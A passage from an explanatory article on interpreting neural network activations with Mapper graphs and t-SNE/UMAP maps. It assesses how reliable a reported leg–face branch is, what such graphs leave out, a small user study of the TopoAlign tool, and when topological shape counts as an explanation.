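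Rathore and colleagues blame the flattening, which is plausible. *FADEx* (2026), which presents a way to measure distortion, shows a point whose true neighbours are spread widely over a flat map. But Mapper could also be responsible. DBSCAN links neighbouring dense regions into one cluster, so two members of a node can be far apart if a chain of other points connects them. If the 381 vectors form a long, thin cluster, a faithful map might spread them out too.

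Counting neighbours would help decide between these explanations. For each of the 381 vectors, a researcher could find its ten nearest neighbours in the full space and check how many belong to the same node. If most do, the maps have split up a compact group. If few do, the maps may be more accurate in scattering the vectors than the graph is in grouping them into a single node.

To check that the branch was real, Rathore and colleagues ran PCA on only the vectors from the two branches, and the legs and faces lay along two distinct directions. We would expect this even if the full set of vectors had no branch. If we take a round cloud, keep only the points close to two lines running out from its centre, and run PCA on those, the plot will show two arms that the full cloud doesn't have.

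DBSCAN also guarantees some separation, because it puts two groups from the same slice into different clusters only if their core points are more than ε apart, and ε was 1,330 at this layer. Mapper therefore can't draw a fork without a gap between the branches, so finding that gap again with PCA adds little.

Their other check is better. They drew the smallest box around the branch's vectors, found about 86,000 neighbouring vectors inside it (more than a quarter of the whole cloud), and ran PCA on these. The leg and face vectors formed groups separate from the vectors around them. Mapper had not selected most of the 86,000 vectors for belonging to the branch, so they could easily have filled the space around it and hidden the branch.

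This check supports the claim that the two groups are unusually compact compared with the points around them. Rathore and colleagues take it as confirmation that the branch "is not spurious", but a fork also requires the groups to meet in a region of mixed cases, which the check does not test. They also report the check for only one branch and judged the result by eye.

New images would provide a fairer test. The graph used 300 photographs from each class, and ImageNet has roughly 700 more per class. People who had not seen the graph could label several hundred patches from the unused photographs as showing legs, faces or both. The researcher would then project the activation vectors for these patches onto the two directions from the original PCA. If legs fell along one direction, faces along the other and mixed patches near the junction, selection could not explain the pattern, because the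 new points would have been chosen without Mapper.

Even without that test, the branch shows a practical advantage of the graph. It grouped rugby players, elephants and wigs, which nobody would have thought to search for together by class name and which were too scattered on the maps to attract attention. Researchers could then run PCA on a few hundred selected vectors instead of 300,000.

### What a Mapper graph leaves out

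A scatter map draws every input as its own dot, though the dot may be badly placed. A Mapper graph draws each node as a single disc, even when the node contains several thousand inputs, so it does not show which inputs are typical, which lie at the edge, or whether the node has a gap in its middle. In the nine-point example, the node at the fork contains the beginnings of both arms, but the disc does not show them.

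The graph also doesn't show distances. It would look the same whether two unconnected pieces were just over ε apart or a hundred times farther. Edges don't represent distance either, since their thickness depends on how many members two nodes share.

A drawn Mapper graph is itself a flat layout, which makes it easy to overlook that these distances are missing. Yan and colleagues write the usual system of springs and repelling nodes as a formula. If $p_u$ is the position of node $u$ on the screen, the program looks for positions that make

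$$\sum_{(u,v) \in E} \left(\|p_u - p_v\| - \ell\right)^2 + \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{k}{\|p_u - p_v\|}$$

as small as possible, where $\ell$ is the preferred length of every edge and $k$ sets the strength of the repulsion. The distances between activation vectors do not appear anywhere. Two pieces of the graph with no edge between them only repel each other, so under this formula alone they would drift apart for ever. The program has to limit them in some other way, such as with a pull towards the centre of the screen, and the final gap between them means nothing.

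The graph also lacks the outliers that DBSCAN discards, which may include the mislabelled cases an engineer most wants to find. A scatter map includes them, although *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* also proves that a t-SNE map does not always show how extreme an outlier is. Finally, the graph loses differences that neither the lens nor the clustering picks up. For example, if the lens is vector length, a ring around the origin becomes a single node or a chain, while a scatter map of a noise-free ring would normally show the ring.

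| What someone wants to know | Mapper graph | t-SNE or UMAP map |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs are most similar to this one? | Gives a list of node members, but not which are closest | Shows some of the closest inputs nearby, but misses many |
| Do intermediate cases connect two groups? | Shows a chain of nodes if the settings suit the data | Can show false gaps and false connections |
| How far apart are two groups? | Does not show this | Shows a distance that may be badly wrong |
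| Where is a rare input? | May leave it out | Shows it, perhaps in a misleading place |

Researchers can answer most of these questions better by calculating distances between the original activation vectors. Mapper graphs and scatter maps are most useful for deciding which distances to calculate.

### Five researchers with both views

Yan and colleagues combine both kinds of picture in TopoAlign, which shows two graphs with a scatter map below each. Selecting a region of a graph highlights its inputs on the maps. The team included the maps to help people interpret the graphs, as earlier work on Mapper recommended.

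Four doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher tried the program. All worked on deep learning and had never used Mapper graphs. Each had a 15-minute tutorial, explored real data for 30 minutes while thinking aloud, and gave a 15-minute interview. All five found the coordinated layout effective for matching regions of the two graphs.

One participant at first took the positions of the nodes to show how close the clusters were. The mistake is understandable, because scatter maps convey information only through position and are familiar to people who work with neural networks. TopoAlign may encourage the misreading by moving matching nodes to similar places in the two graphs. Position therefore helps users compare the two graphs, but it means very little within one graph. Yan and colleagues took the mistake as a sign that users need clearer guidance.

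Another participant wanted to work in the opposite direction, selecting points on the scatter map to see which graph nodes contained them. This would help check suspicious gaps. If two separate clusters on a t-SNE map belonged to one chain of nodes, the gap between them might be an artefact of the map.

The study cannot show whether the graphs help people understand a network better than scatter maps do, because it had no group that used only scatter maps and no task with a known right answer. Yan and colleagues describe the feedback as initial impressions. A controlled experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give the same activations to three groups, one with scatter maps, one with Mapper graphs and one with both, and ask them to find label errors, such as the seven photographs of cars labelled "cassette player" that Liu and colleagues found in ImageNet. They should also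 count false discoveries, since a picture that suggests more patterns will probably suggest more wrong ones.

### Describing a network and explaining it

Suppose the leg–face fork passed every test. We would then have a correct description of how layer 4c arranges these patches, but not necessarily an explanation of anything the network does. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, examines this difference using an account of explanation by the philosopher Daniel Kostić. On this account, a topological property explains a fact only if four conditions hold:

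1. The system has the property.
2. The fact is true.
3. The fact would have been different if the property had been different.
4. The property answers the question of why the fact is true.

The third condition is the hard one to meet. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm, so the barometer does not explain it.

A small example from Chris Olah satisfies all four. One class of points lies on a line between −1/3 and 1/3, and the other lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A hidden layer with only one neuron, whose activation function always rises, keeps the points in the same order. The inner class therefore stays between the two parts of the outer class, and no single threshold can separate them. With two hidden neurons, one can respond above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and the inner class is wherever only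 the first responds. The one-neuron network's failure follows mathematically from the shape of the data and the width of the layer.

Studies with Mapper rarely come close to this standard. Rabiza considers one by Spannaus and colleagues, who drew a Mapper graph of a text classifier's predictions. Messages from a discussion group on atheism and another on religion formed scattered, overlapping clusters, and the classifier often misclassified them. But the researchers did not change the clusters to see whether the errors changed. Rabiza concludes that the graph summarises the classifier's behaviour after the fact and does not explain it.

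Rabiza is somewhat less critical of Purvine and colleagues. As they added noise to the images, the class branches in their ResNet-18 graphs deteriorated and accuracy fell. Rabiza thinks this makes it plausible that a less organised shape would impair the network. The evidence seems weaker than that, because the noise changed the input and could have damaged the branches and the accuracy separately.

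The strongest of these cases involves a network's weights instead of its activations. Gabrielsson and Carlsson found that the small image filters in a network's first layer tend to form a circle of edge detectors at every angle. They then trained networks on handwritten digits with the first layer fixed to an ideal circle of filters, fixed to random filters, or left free to learn. When the networks were tested on photographs of house numbers instead, those with the circle were clearly the most accurate. Rabiza points out that this shows that adding the circle helps, but not that removing it from a network that has learned it would do harm.

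Rabiza calls most of the published cases "candidate explanations", and adds that any explanation comes from the shape itself, not from the graph that displays it. This seems right for the leg–face fork. The graph gives researchers something to test, just as a flat activation atlas gave them the idea of pasting a baseball onto a picture of a whale.

Testing whether the shape matters is harder than testing whether a direction matters. If moving a vector from the leg branch to the face branch changed the network's answer, that would show that the network uses the difference between the two positions. It would not show that the fork plays any part, since two unconnected clusters in the same positions could have the same effect. Rabiza recognises that changing a topological feature usually changes many other things at once. One could retrain the network with a penalty that pulls the two branches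 together, and train a comparison network whose activations shift by the same amount without closing the fork. If only the first network began to confuse legs with faces, that would be stronger evidence that the fork explains why the original network can tell them apart.
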